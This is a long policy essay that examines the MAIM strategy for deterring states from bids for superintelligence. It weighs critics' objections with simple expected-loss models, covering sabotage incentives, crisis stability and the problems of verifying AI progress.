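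Another measure is to build large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance", the Cold War idea that nuclear forces should aim at military bases and spare the population. An attack on a data centre that shares its power supply with a city could also cut the city's power, putting the national government under much more pressure to retaliate.

States would also need to be able to tell a data centre used to pursue superintelligence from one that answers customers' questions. Spies can provide some of this information. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage also gives states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps with AI systems doing some of the inspecting so that people from the rival state see fewer secrets. A state that is not pursuing superintelligence might accept inspections to avoid being attacked by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence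 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* disputes that inspectors or spies could tell the two kinds of data centre apart.

The oddest recommendation, at first sight, is that states should not protect their AI projects too well. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take years, make companies less competitive and leave the world less stable. He cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory to observe military activity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, a state that wanted to deter them could threaten only missile strikes, which would be much more dangerous.

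The recommendation makes more sense when compared with mutual assured destruction, in which each side's weapons had to be safe but its cities had to stay exposed. Under MAIM, AI projects take the place of the cities, and a fortified data centre would be a little like the missile shields that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited. But a government could accept exposed cities partly because it had no good way to protect them. It can protect a data centre, though doing so is slow and expensive, so it would have to choose to leave its most valuable technology open to attack.

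### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence is one of three parts in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It works only on governments that have something to lose. The second part, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other "rogue actors" who might use it to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where advanced AI chips are, and want companies to guard the weights of dangerous models and build in safeguards against misuse.

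The two parts cover different abilities. Hendrycks thinks an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses would give one superpower little reason to sabotage another, since biological weapons appeal mostly to those who cannot get nuclear ones. China and the United States would both be safer if terrorists lacked such a system, so they could cooperate to restrict it. An AI system that could find submarines would matter little to terrorists but a great deal to a nuclear power.

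Some tools would serve both purposes. Verifying where chips are could reveal a smuggling network and help show a rival that nobody was assembling a secret data centre. Security is harder to reconcile with both purposes. Companies would have to protect model weights against criminals and terrorists while leaving their projects visible and vulnerable to a rival superpower. This is possible because a superpower has far better hackers, but it would be hard to maintain if those hackers sold or lost what they stole.

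The third part, competitiveness, covers how a state can stay strong without seeking dominance. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he does not expect companies to stop voluntarily. He wants states to compete in areas such as robotics, drones and AI chips. The main American advantage is in chips, but the last stage of the supply chain is in Taiwan. Hendrycks reported that many forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion this decade at 20% or more. The paper therefore recommends making AI chips in the United States. It also recommends making drones there and setting legal rules for AI agents.

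In the example above, this part raises the value of caution from 0 towards 30, because a state that can grow rich and defend itself with ordinary AI has more to lose from a failed bid. But the state could use the same chips and many of the same researchers for a bid, so following the advice on competitiveness also makes it more capable of the bid that the first part is supposed to deter.

### A forecast and a recommendation

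*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, or hold back from their own because they expect sabotage. It calls this the "default regime" and recommends that governments turn it into a deliberate doctrine, with the stabilising measures just described.

In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that his forecast described "where the world might be at later", and he did not claim that Chinese officials were already thinking this way. There are some signs that Americans have begun to. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by a former national security adviser who wants the United States to start preparing drills in response to Chinese AI development. One former official's report is weak evidence of what a president would do, but it suggests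 that the idea has spread beyond AI researchers.

The CAIS Action Fund, a sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, has urged policymakers to put the strategy into action. In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on other countries' AI projects. They say they are describing an incentive that states will have anyway and trying to make it less dangerous.

That defence depends on the forecast that states would prepare to sabotage each other's projects regardless, in which case an agreed escalation ladder and remote data centres can only help. If states would otherwise have paid little attention to each other's projects, a doctrine of preparing sabotage could create the danger that Hendrycks and colleagues want to manage.

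Someone could also accept the forecast but favour the opposite policy. For example, an American official who expected Chinese sabotage might decide to bury the data centres and promise severe retaliation.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's clarified version

By September 2025, several critics had compared MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD) and found MAIM lacking. Hendrycks had already told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely to allude to MAD. In their essay, Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison a teaching device and say the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI.

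Under both mutual assured destruction and MAIM, each side is vulnerable to the other, and knowing this is supposed to keep both from trying to dominate. But mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM acts while its rival is still building. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They infer that MAIM does not need a secure second strike. The victim also does not need to know who sabotaged its project, since a project that keeps failing is a poor investment whoever causes the failures.

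"Superintelligence Strategy" calls sabotaging a rival's AI project "preemption", though in the older usage it is closer to prevention. The choice of word matters to the paper's argument that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. A government that accepted this argument would see little difference between the two terms, but the government building the superintelligence would probably describe its project as research.

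MAIM is also meant to be more temporary than mutual assured destruction, which has to prevent nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement with better verification. In the podcast, Hendrycks said that states might still allow superintelligence much later if they developed it multilaterally, with a clear plan to share the benefits.

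Their main example of crossing the line is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Hendrycks describing it as a fleet of thousands of AIs, and saying that it would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. This is a more useful line than "AGI", which Hendrycks and Khoja agree would be too vague for a rival to learn anything from. But it doesn't specify how much human involvement would make AI research merely assisted rather than fully autonomous.

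They do not think the line has to be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is some evidence that a vague threat can deter, but China would have other reasons to leave the grid alone, including one that Hendrycks himself mentions, which is that the two countries depend on each other's economies.

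Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. If other states object most strongly to an intelligence recursion, the determined state has a reason to choose a less risky method. It must also divert money from research to protection. And if it keeps going after several warnings and refuses all talks, its rivals learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but they fall short of the five-step argument's conclusion, which is that no state makes a bid at all.

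The essay's most attractive claim is that deterrence leads to cooperation. States have been slow to set up inspections of each other's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think fear of sabotage would give them a reason to, because a state that can show what its computers are doing is less likely to have them sabotaged. Inspections could then gradually replace espionage as the way states monitor each other.

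### The case against the alternatives

The March 2025 paper presents MAIM as an improvement on three other strategies. The first is to leave AI development unrestricted. As Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, supporters oppose safety testing requirements and limits on chip exports, and want American companies to keep publishing the weights of advanced models. They expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this strategy would give dangerous abilities to terrorists and rival states. Their objection is a good one when applied to biological weapons, where an attacker needs to succeed only once, though few people hold every part of the view they describe.

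The second strategy is a voluntary moratorium, in which states stop development if AI gains a dangerous ability. But armed forces want many of those abilities, such as hacking. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals would not agree to stop unless they could detect violations and prevent them from succeeding.

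This is a strong objection to a moratorium that relies on promises, but a moratorium with inspections and enforcement is similar to the mature form of MAIM. An August 2026 article listed on Adam Khoja's AI Frontiers author page argues that the United States and China could slow AI development without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. If that is right, states may not need a long period of mutual sabotage threats before reaching an agreement.

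The third is a monopoly, such as the Manhattan Project for AGI that the US-China commission recommended in 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites would spot the construction and that China would not wait for the result. Hendrycks also says that the American lead is too small to rely on. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, his *Time* article with Schmidt, opens with the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence. The objection to monopoly is persuasive if rivals would intervene but weaker if they would only complain, and the five steps do not establish which they would do.

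### Delaney's three premises

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes the forecast easier to judge in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* by splitting it into three premises and saying how likely he finds each one. He considers the case where the United States leads and China responds.

The first premise is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. Delaney estimates a probability of about 70% that this premise is true. He expects Chinese officials to understand AI better as it improves. But many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, and officials may find talk of a decisive advantage far-fetched.

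The second is that China, if it expects this, will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. Delaney gives this about a 60% chance. Few governments would put anything above their own survival, but China might believe it could catch up by copying or stealing American models, and bombing another power's civilian AI projects would be a radical step.

His third premise, which he also puts at about 60%, is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Hendrycks and colleagues develop this premise the least. They argue that no state will make a bid for dominance because sabotage is likely, but a sabotaged state could also repair its data centres, move them underground and strike back. Delaney thinks the American public would much rather avoid a major war than achieve dominance. Politicians might still see backing down as weakness.

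Because each premise assumes the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions that chance should be higher, because the second premise already includes a six-month delay and the first two premises have a combined probability of 42%. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China attacks, causes a long delay and gets the United States to give up. It also leaves out the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues most hope for, in which the United States expects sabotage and never makes a bid, leaving China nothing to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility but does not estimate its probability.

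His estimates are personal judgements, but small changes to them would make little difference. Someone who gave every premise 80% would still give the conclusion only about 51%. That is high enough for a government to plan for sabotage, but far too low to support Hendrycks and Khoja's statement that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate.

Delaney finds that reasonable people can disagree about the recommendation because they disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without a long pause, and how good a future shared with China would be. For example, someone who thinks alignment needs many more years may accept some risk of war to get them, while someone who fears nuclear winter most may not.

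These views lead to contradictory advice on how to build data centres. Supporters of MAIM would put them in remote places with less than the highest level of security. Those who want the United States to race would harden them, spread AI training over many sites and commit the country to severe retaliation. Delaney suggests that both groups should pay for research on verification, since a government might want an agreement later whichever policy it chooses now.

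## Does threatening sabotage create stability or a reason to strike first?

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither side could gain by attacking first, but MAIM works only if a state can, because sabotage that was bound to fail would not deter anyone. RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected to MAIM about a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, they doubted that the threat was credible and warned that it could make the rivalry much less stable. In 2026, Mazarr wrote that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He attributes the nuclear peace to guaranteed retaliation, which made a first strike futile, and argues that MAIM would turn first strikes into an accepted practice.

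Wildeford and Delaney make a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that retaliation under MAIM would be less reliable, and that a victim might not know who had sabotaged its project, whereas the source of a thousand-missile attack would have been obvious.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, but argue that critics should not judge preemption by the standards of retaliation. They add that mutual assured destruction succeeded even though events strained its assumptions. This is a fair answer to critics who reject MAIM only because it lacks a secure second strike. But crisis stability depends on whether a frightened state does better to strike or to wait, and this question applies to any two rivals who can seriously hurt each other.

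### When does a preventive attack pay?

Ellsberg's comparison of striking with waiting can be adapted to sabotage. Suppose a state is watching a rival's AI project, and let

- *q* be the chance, as the state sees it, that the project will lead to its defeat,
- *D* be the loss from defeat,
- *s* be the chance that sabotage prevents a defeat that would otherwise happen, and
- *R* be the expected cost of retaliation.

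If the state waits, its expected loss is *qD*. If it strikes, it may still be defeated because the sabotage fails, and it also faces retaliation, so its expected loss is *qD*(1 − *s*) + *R*. Striking is therefore better when

*q* × *D* × *s* > *R*.

With invented values of 100 for *D*, 0.5 for *s* and 20 for *R*, the state strikes once *q* exceeds 40%. If the rival hardens its project until *s* is 0.1, the left side is at most 10, even when the state is certain of defeat. That is less than *R*, so striking is never worthwhile.

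A nuclear submarine can make a threat credible without giving its owner a reason to attack first, because the crew waits for the other side to strike. Under MAIM, a state's threat to sabotage a project is credible only if the state would benefit from carrying it out. So anything that makes the threat more believable, such as better cyberweapons, also makes a state willing to attack on less suspicion.

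This need not lead to constant attacks, because suspicion might stay below the threshold unless the rival makes a bid for superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives some reason to expect low suspicion. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that Washington would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. If Chinese leaders thought each of these claims was 70% likely, assuming the earlier ones were true, *q* would be about 34%, below the 40% threshold. At 75% each, *q* would be about 42%, and they would strike. Fear of losing control of AI would raise *q* further, because American intentions would then offer little reassurance.

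### Hundreds of targets in a nuclear power's homeland

Mazarr objects to the threat itself because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If a state used them, the harm from nuclear retaliation (*R*) could easily be as large as the harm from the defeat it feared (*D*). When *R* is at least as large as *D*, striking never leaves the state better off, even if it is certain of the danger and the attack is sure to work.

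The most severe option Delaney lists for China illustrates this objection. A nuclear weapon detonated high above the United States could damage electronics across much of the country, and Delaney thinks it could set AI development back by years. It would reach far more data centres than missiles aimed at individual buildings, but it would also be a nuclear attack on the United States.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main answer is the escalation ladder. A state does not have to destroy every data centre to stop one project, and would start with limited sabotage. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own models with military work, even though every data centre was still running.

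Deniability makes such actions more attractive. Suppose retaliation would inflict a loss of 20 on the attacker, but the victim has only a one in four chance of identifying the attacker and retaliating. The expected loss falls to 5, and the threshold for striking falls from 40% to 10%. Limited, deniable sabotage is a good answer to Mazarr's doubts about credibility, but it gives states a reason to attack on much weaker evidence.

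Sabotage may also achieve too little. A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post in which Hendrycks announced the strategy, objected that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days to weeks, and that several somewhat independent companies run dozens of major data centre campuses. If each attack caused a two-week delay, a six-month delay would take thirteen successful attacks, and the defenders would repair the flaws that each one exposed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether repeated sabotage is viable, and warns that governments may be too slow to develop the methods they need.

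Even a long delay prevents defeat only if the saboteur uses the time to catch up or reach an agreement. The *s* in the rule is therefore probably lower than the chance that an attack damages its target. But a rival that is only a few months behind could gain a lot from a few months' delay.

Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage both to deter a project anonymously and to communicate a state's growing discomfort, but these aims are hard to combine. A government could not tell from a series of mysterious failures which activity to stop or whom to negotiate with. To make this clear, the saboteur would have to reveal itself, at least privately, and accept a higher risk of retaliation.

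The lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder are still its most plausible part. Delaney notes that cyberattacks between states are already normal, while physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted practice. The ladder makes a small attack less likely to start a war by accident, but if small attacks fail, it does not make the threat of larger ones any more credible.

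### Escaping punishment by finishing first

Mazarr also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. Its rivals' threats would fail when they mattered most. A state that feared sabotage would have a reason to hurry, perhaps by skipping safety tests, and its rivals would have a reason to strike before it reached superintelligence.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If it did prove too fast, they say, states could use inspections to enforce earlier limits with wider safety margins. Earlier limits would give states more time, but they would have to act when the danger was further off and probably less certain. For example, a state that needed to be 40% sure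 of the danger before striking might have to strike when it was only 20% sure, or lose the opportunity.

This objection is in some tension with Mazarr's forecast of a gradual, uneven transition. If that forecast is right, no state will suddenly finish and escape its rivals' reach. A leading state would still have to build defences against sabotage and would still face its rivals' nuclear forces. Mazarr can reply that he is testing MAIM against the sudden transition its supporters fear. In that case, the objection is a good one against MAIM on its own assumptions, but much weaker as a prediction about a gradual transition.

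### A hair trigger

A government with secure nuclear forces has time to check a warning before it acts, but under MAIM, a state that waits for better evidence may lose its chance to act.

This example keeps the earlier values, but assumes that *q* is 45% and that spies will discover within a year whether the project is a real threat. The state can strike now, or wait and strike only if the threat proves real. The table shows its expected loss.

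| | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Strike now | 42.5 |
| Wait, if sabotage will still have a 50% chance of working | 31.5 |
| Wait, if that chance will have fallen to 10% | 45 |

If the project will remain vulnerable, the state should wait for proof, even though *q* is already above the 40% threshold, because waiting avoids retaliation in the 55% of cases where its fears are mistaken. If the project will soon be out of reach, the state does better to strike now, even though the project is more likely than not to be harmless. By the time proof arrives, sabotage will do the state more harm than good.

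Mazarr quotes Rehman and colleagues, who warned that each side might watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". AI Frontiers argues that the danger is worse if states cannot easily observe each other's projects.

Governments can prepare to use force based on bad intelligence, including intelligence that AI has produced. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

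The nuclear comparison may exaggerate the danger in one respect. A successful first strike on a country's nuclear forces would destroy its means of retaliation, so its leaders might feel they had to launch their missiles or lose them. Sabotaging a data centre leaves those missiles intact, and the victim can take weeks to investigate. The state considering sabotage faces most of the pressure to act quickly, at least until an attack on a data centre leads to a wider conflict. This makes an immediate nuclear exchange less likely than the phrase "balance of terror" suggests, but does little to prevent a first act of sabotage.

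### Would states have the same incentive without a doctrine?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mistaken attacks, poor information and sudden breakthroughs are problems with any race to superintelligence, and that critics blame MAIM for ones it is meant to reduce. Spies and military hackers already have a mandate to watch rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja think the same incentives would produce unstructured attacks if there were no escalation ladder, no discussions of limits and no form of verification.

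MAIM's defenders are right that governments do not need a doctrine to fear a rival's superintelligence. If *q* and *D* are high enough, some officials will propose sabotage whatever the policy is called. Critics who warn of mistaken attacks also have to explain why a race without MAIM would have fewer of them.

But the incentive can change, because *s* and *R* depend partly on policy. A government that follows MAIM's advice would leave its projects vulnerable, keeping *s* high. It would also establish in advance that some forms of sabotage are tolerable, which would probably lower *R*. A government that instead hardened its data centres and promised severe retaliation would lower *s* and raise *R*.

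A public threat also gives the state that makes it more to lose by doing nothing. In their Time article, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that the United States "must make clear" its position on destabilising projects. Suppose that after such a warning, a government would lose 5 in credibility if it failed to act when a rival seemed to ignore it. Striking then becomes the better choice once *q* × *D* × *s* exceeds *R* − 5, so with the original values the threshold falls from 40% to 30%. The warning is meant to persuade the rival not to begin, and it may succeed, but it makes an attack more likely if the rival begins anyway or only seems to.

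Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran shows that states sometimes use force to delay a dangerous technology. However, Iran could not respond by destroying American cities, so the United States faced a much lower *R* than it would if it attacked China. The comparison is better evidence that the incentive to use force exists than that two nuclear powers could manage it safely.

### Vulnerable projects or protected ones?

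MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, but crisis stability improves if they are protected. Mutual assured destruction could meet both requirements because cities were exposed while weapons were protected. An AI project resembles a city because it is valuable enough for a rival to threaten, but it also resembles a weapon because the rival may fear it as a source of military power. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military strength, so a victim could see an attack on it as more serious than the attacker intended.

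Mazarr favours protecting AI infrastructure by hiding and dispersing parts of it, hardening and actively defending likely targets, and building in redundancy. He also wants a country to keep various means of retaliation, so that no attacker could expect to strike with impunity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

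Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening can look like a drastic escalation, and that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic. The table above partly supports them, because it implies that protection is most dangerous while it is being built. If China saw the United States starting to move its most important data centres underground, Chinese leaders would know that *s* was about to fall. They might strike before the work was finished, even though a strike on the completed bunkers would be pointless.

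The effect of protection also depends on which kind of attack it stops, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out. Suppose a cyberattack has the original values, an *s* of 0.5 and an *R* of 20, while a missile strike has an *s* of 0.8 and an *R* of 60. A state that is 80% sure a project means defeat would gain 20 on average from the cyberattack and 4 from the missile strike, so it would choose the cyberattack. If hardening then cut the cyberattack's chance of success to 0.1, only the missile strike would still leave the state better off. The state would now have to be more than 75% sure of defeat, up from 40%, to gain from any attack. Attacks would therefore be less likely, but those that did happen would be much more dangerous.

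The conclusion that a state never gains by striking a well-protected project is also limited to strikes on the project itself, and a desperate government may have other options. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, whose AI programme is weak, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A rival with a well-protected project would therefore still have to consider the risk of war if that protection convinced Russian leaders they were going to lose.

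These are good reasons to introduce protection gradually, preferably on both sides and with some explanation of its purpose. They are less convincing reasons to keep projects permanently exposed. Patell and Guest note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability, even when this made it somewhat less able to win a war, but it would be harder to choose to leave a data centre open to attack when it could be protected.

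### The size of the prize

Another objection is that superintelligence may be so valuable that sabotage cannot deter anyone from seeking it. One critic calls this the "Jackpot Jinx". Nuclear war would be a disaster for both sides, but superintelligence could bring anything from extinction to almost unlimited abundance. The critic models a choice between moderate AI development, an aggressive bid for superintelligence and an attack on the rival's project. Because a successful bid has a potentially infinite payoff, it looks better than moderation, and attacking the rival also becomes more attractive.

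The argument holds even if the payoff is finite. In the earlier example, where a bid cost 20, caution was worth 30 and the prize was worth 100, the chance of sabotage had to exceed 50% to deter the state. If the prize is worth 1,000, that chance has to exceed 95%.

A larger prize can also make the rival quicker to attack. If the rival's loss from defeat is 1,000 instead of 100, and the other values in the rule stay the same, its threshold for striking falls from 40% to 4%. Higher stakes therefore make the leading state harder to deter and also make its rival more willing to strike, a combination that is a more serious problem for MAIM than either change alone.

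Infinite payoffs, however, make the comparison meaningless. If moderate development has even a small chance of reaching the same abundance later, its expected value is infinite too. With a finite prize, the result depends on how much of it a cautious state could still expect to get. Suppose caution gives a state a 30% chance of eventually getting the full 1,000. Caution is then worth 300, and a 68% chance of sabotage is enough to deter a bid. Sharing the benefits of superintelligence could therefore strengthen deterrence more than modestly better cyberweapons would.

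The possibility of extinction also makes a bid less valuable, as it did in the race models. The jackpot argument is strongest for leaders who think superintelligence is likely to be safe and who expect little from a future in which other states also have it.

### A safe way to comply

Schelling's standard is that a threat should leave a state better off complying than defying it. Rehman and colleagues doubted that MAIM meets this standard. A state that stops developing advanced AI to avoid sabotage loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose through sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

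Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat applies to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state that complies can keep its chips, its AI companies and most of its research, so it gives up much less than it would by losing the programme. This is a good answer to an objection about halting all AI development.

Threatening sabotage works only if rivals leave a compliant state alone. MIRI describes a deterrent threat as a credible commitment to punish a state if it crosses a clearly communicated line. Staying behind the line therefore has to make punishment less likely. But a compliant state would still have many of the computers and researchers it would need to cross the line, so its rival would still have some reason to worry.

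Suppose a rival puts *q* at 80% for a state that is making a bid and 30% for one that is complying. With a threshold of 40%, the rival attacks only the state making the bid, so complying protects a state from attack. Now suppose that deniable sabotage lowers the threshold to 10%. The rival then has a reason to attack both states, and complying no longer protects either. Sabotage that is very easy to get away with can therefore weaken deterrence, even though it makes the threat more credible. Verification would help by reducing the rival's suspicion of a state that complies.

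A state that holds back on AI development also has to worry about what its rival is building. Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. He thinks a Chinese government worried enough to use sabotage would likely also accept limits on its own development in exchange for an American slowdown. Complying would be much safer under a mutual limit, but the two states would have to do some negotiating to reach one, perhaps during a crisis.

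Promises about the more distant future are harder to believe. Patell and Guest discuss two obstacles to an American promise not to use superintelligence against other states. A government that gained overwhelming power would have much less to lose by breaking its word, and its leaders or their aims might have changed by then. Both obstacles would also apply to a Chinese promise. They add that a promise may not have to last indefinitely, because the other side might expect to catch up. An arrangement that both sides expected to survive the next few years could be enough for a state deciding whether to hold back this year.

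## Can rivals judge each other's AI progress well enough to deter?

A government can credibly threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence only if it can tell that a bid is under way. Nuclear forces were not always easy to watch either. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, by a margin they called the "missile gap". By September 1961 satellites had photographed much of the country, and American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had about 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers, far fewer than it had feared. Missile silos take a long time to dig and stay where they are, so the two governments could later sign treaties that relied on satellites to count them.

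### What outsiders can see

Satellites can find large data centres, which need big buildings, cooling equipment and heavy power lines. Analysts can estimate a site's electricity use. They can also track purchases of the most advanced chips, because few companies make them.

These signs give a rough idea of how much computing power a country has, but not of what the computers are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of AI systems doing research, and the building looks much the same from above. A satellite also cannot detect a better algorithm, or a model that a company has finished but not released.

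Secret algorithms can add more uncertainty to estimates of a rival's AI progress than errors in counting its chips. Suppose analysts estimate that a rival has 100,000 advanced chips and are right to within 20%. If its secret methods get one to four times as much out of each chip as the best published ones, its chips could do the work of 80,000 to 480,000 chips running published methods. A perfect count would only narrow that range to 100,000–400,000.

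Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, based his objection to MAIM on this problem in an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. He argues that it relies too heavily on watching computing power, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter just as much. His example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American developers spent on their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

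DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence that chip counts can mislead, but it is a limited precedent for a secret attempt to gain a decisive lead. DeepSeek published the model, and R1 only roughly matched American models. A state seeking a decisive lead would probably combine an efficient algorithm with a very large stock of chips, and its rivals could still see signs of the chips.

Arnold also doubts that spies can keep up with so many developers, counting at least a dozen American laboratories that work on frontier models, some at several sites. Spying may be easier for China for now, because American companies protect their secrets poorly. Leading Chinese companies help outsiders by publishing many of their models, but foreign agents find the companies harder to infiltrate. The number of laboratories would matter less if a bid for superintelligence needed one of the few very large concentrations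 of chips.

### False alarms and missed bids

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed advances. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might think it was pursuing superintelligence. Or American spies might overlook a powerful new model design until it was too late to respond.

False alarms can be common even when intelligence is quite good. Suppose that 5% of suspicious-looking projects are real bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 90% of the real bids and 10% of the rest. The table shows the results for 1,000 suspicious projects, an unrealistically large number that makes the proportions easy to see.

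| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bid | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless project | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The agencies flag 140 projects, of which only 45, or about 32%, are real threats. Harmless projects are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

In the earlier example, a state gained from striking if it thought its chance of defeat was above 40%, so a flag would not be enough to make it strike. If deniable sabotage lowered that threshold to 10%, a flag could be enough to make it act, and it would sabotage about two harmless projects for every real one.

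If a second source, equally accurate and completely independent, also flagged a project, the chance that it was a real bid for superintelligence would rise to about 81%. But a state that waited for both sources would miss 19% of real bids instead of 10%, and the second report might take months. Sources also tend to share mistakes. Two analysts who both assume that only a bid for superintelligence would need so many chips will both mistake the cloud computing service for one.

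Nobody has good evidence for the starting figure of 5%, because no state has made a bid of this kind. An official who initially thought that half of all suspicious projects were real would be 90% sure after one flag. Two officials could therefore read the same report and disagree about whether to attack, even if they agreed on how reliable the agencies were.

Projects that the agencies do not flag are much less worrying, since only 5 in 860, or about 0.6%, are real bids. A state with a harmless project could therefore gain by letting its rival inspect it. A state making a bid would try to hide it, and Arnold expects such a state to spread false information that makes it seem less advanced. If concealment cut the share of real bids that the agencies flagged from 90% to 50%, they would miss 25 bids instead of 5. Only 21% of flagged projects would then be real bids, because the number of false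 alarms would not change.

### A line that both sides can recognise

In an April 2025 analysis for MIRI, David Abecassis listed seven conditions that deterrence requires. Three concern the red line, the point at which a state would carry out its threat. The rival must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to detect a crossing and explain clearly where the line is. The other four are that the threatening state has the means to act, that it has the will to act, that the threatened harm outweighs the rival's likely gain, and that the rival's leaders respond to incentives.

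Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion comes too late to serve as the red line. The recursion might be very fast, and the step from permitted work, such as AI systems writing software on their own, to a decisive advantage might be short. A developer could also use what strategists call "salami slicing", approaching the line gradually with no single step that seemed worth a confrontation.

Abecassis also sees problems with drawing the line earlier, at models that could automate AI research but are not yet doing so. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research, so the line would forbid a lot of ordinary progress. A foreign government would also have to judge models' capabilities from a distance, when even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Developers can then make a finished model considerably more capable through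 further training or better tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it could detect only through those inspections. It could instead threaten assets unrelated to AI, but he expects other states to resist that kind of blackmail. The reasoning is not completely circular, since spies can learn something without inspections, and a state might accept inspectors to avoid an attack based on poor evidence. But the threat would be most useful for getting inspections when the state making it already had fairly good intelligence.

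Abecassis prefers much earlier red lines, for instance at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments could monitor these more easily, but such early limits would delay some of the benefits of AI.

The false-alarm example shows how much a recognisable line could help. Suppose both governments know of a limit on the size of data centres. Every real bid exceeds it, but 90% of the harmless projects stay below it. Only 95 of the 950 harmless projects remain suspicious, so a flagged project above the limit is a real bid about 83% of the time, up from 32% without the limit. This improvement comes from having fewer harmless projects to mistake for bids, since the agencies are no more accurate.

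That improvement depends on companies accepting the limit for ordinary AI, which many of them want to expand. It also depends on nobody finding a way to reach superintelligence with few chips, so Arnold's doubts about algorithms apply to this line too.

### Espionage and ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the line has to be precise. They argue that ambiguity can even be useful, because a rival that does not know where the line is may stay well away from it. They point out that courts enforce vague legal standards such as "reasonable" behaviour. Governments could clarify the line through continuing talks, and if those failed, an early act of limited sabotage would make clear that the rival had gone too far.

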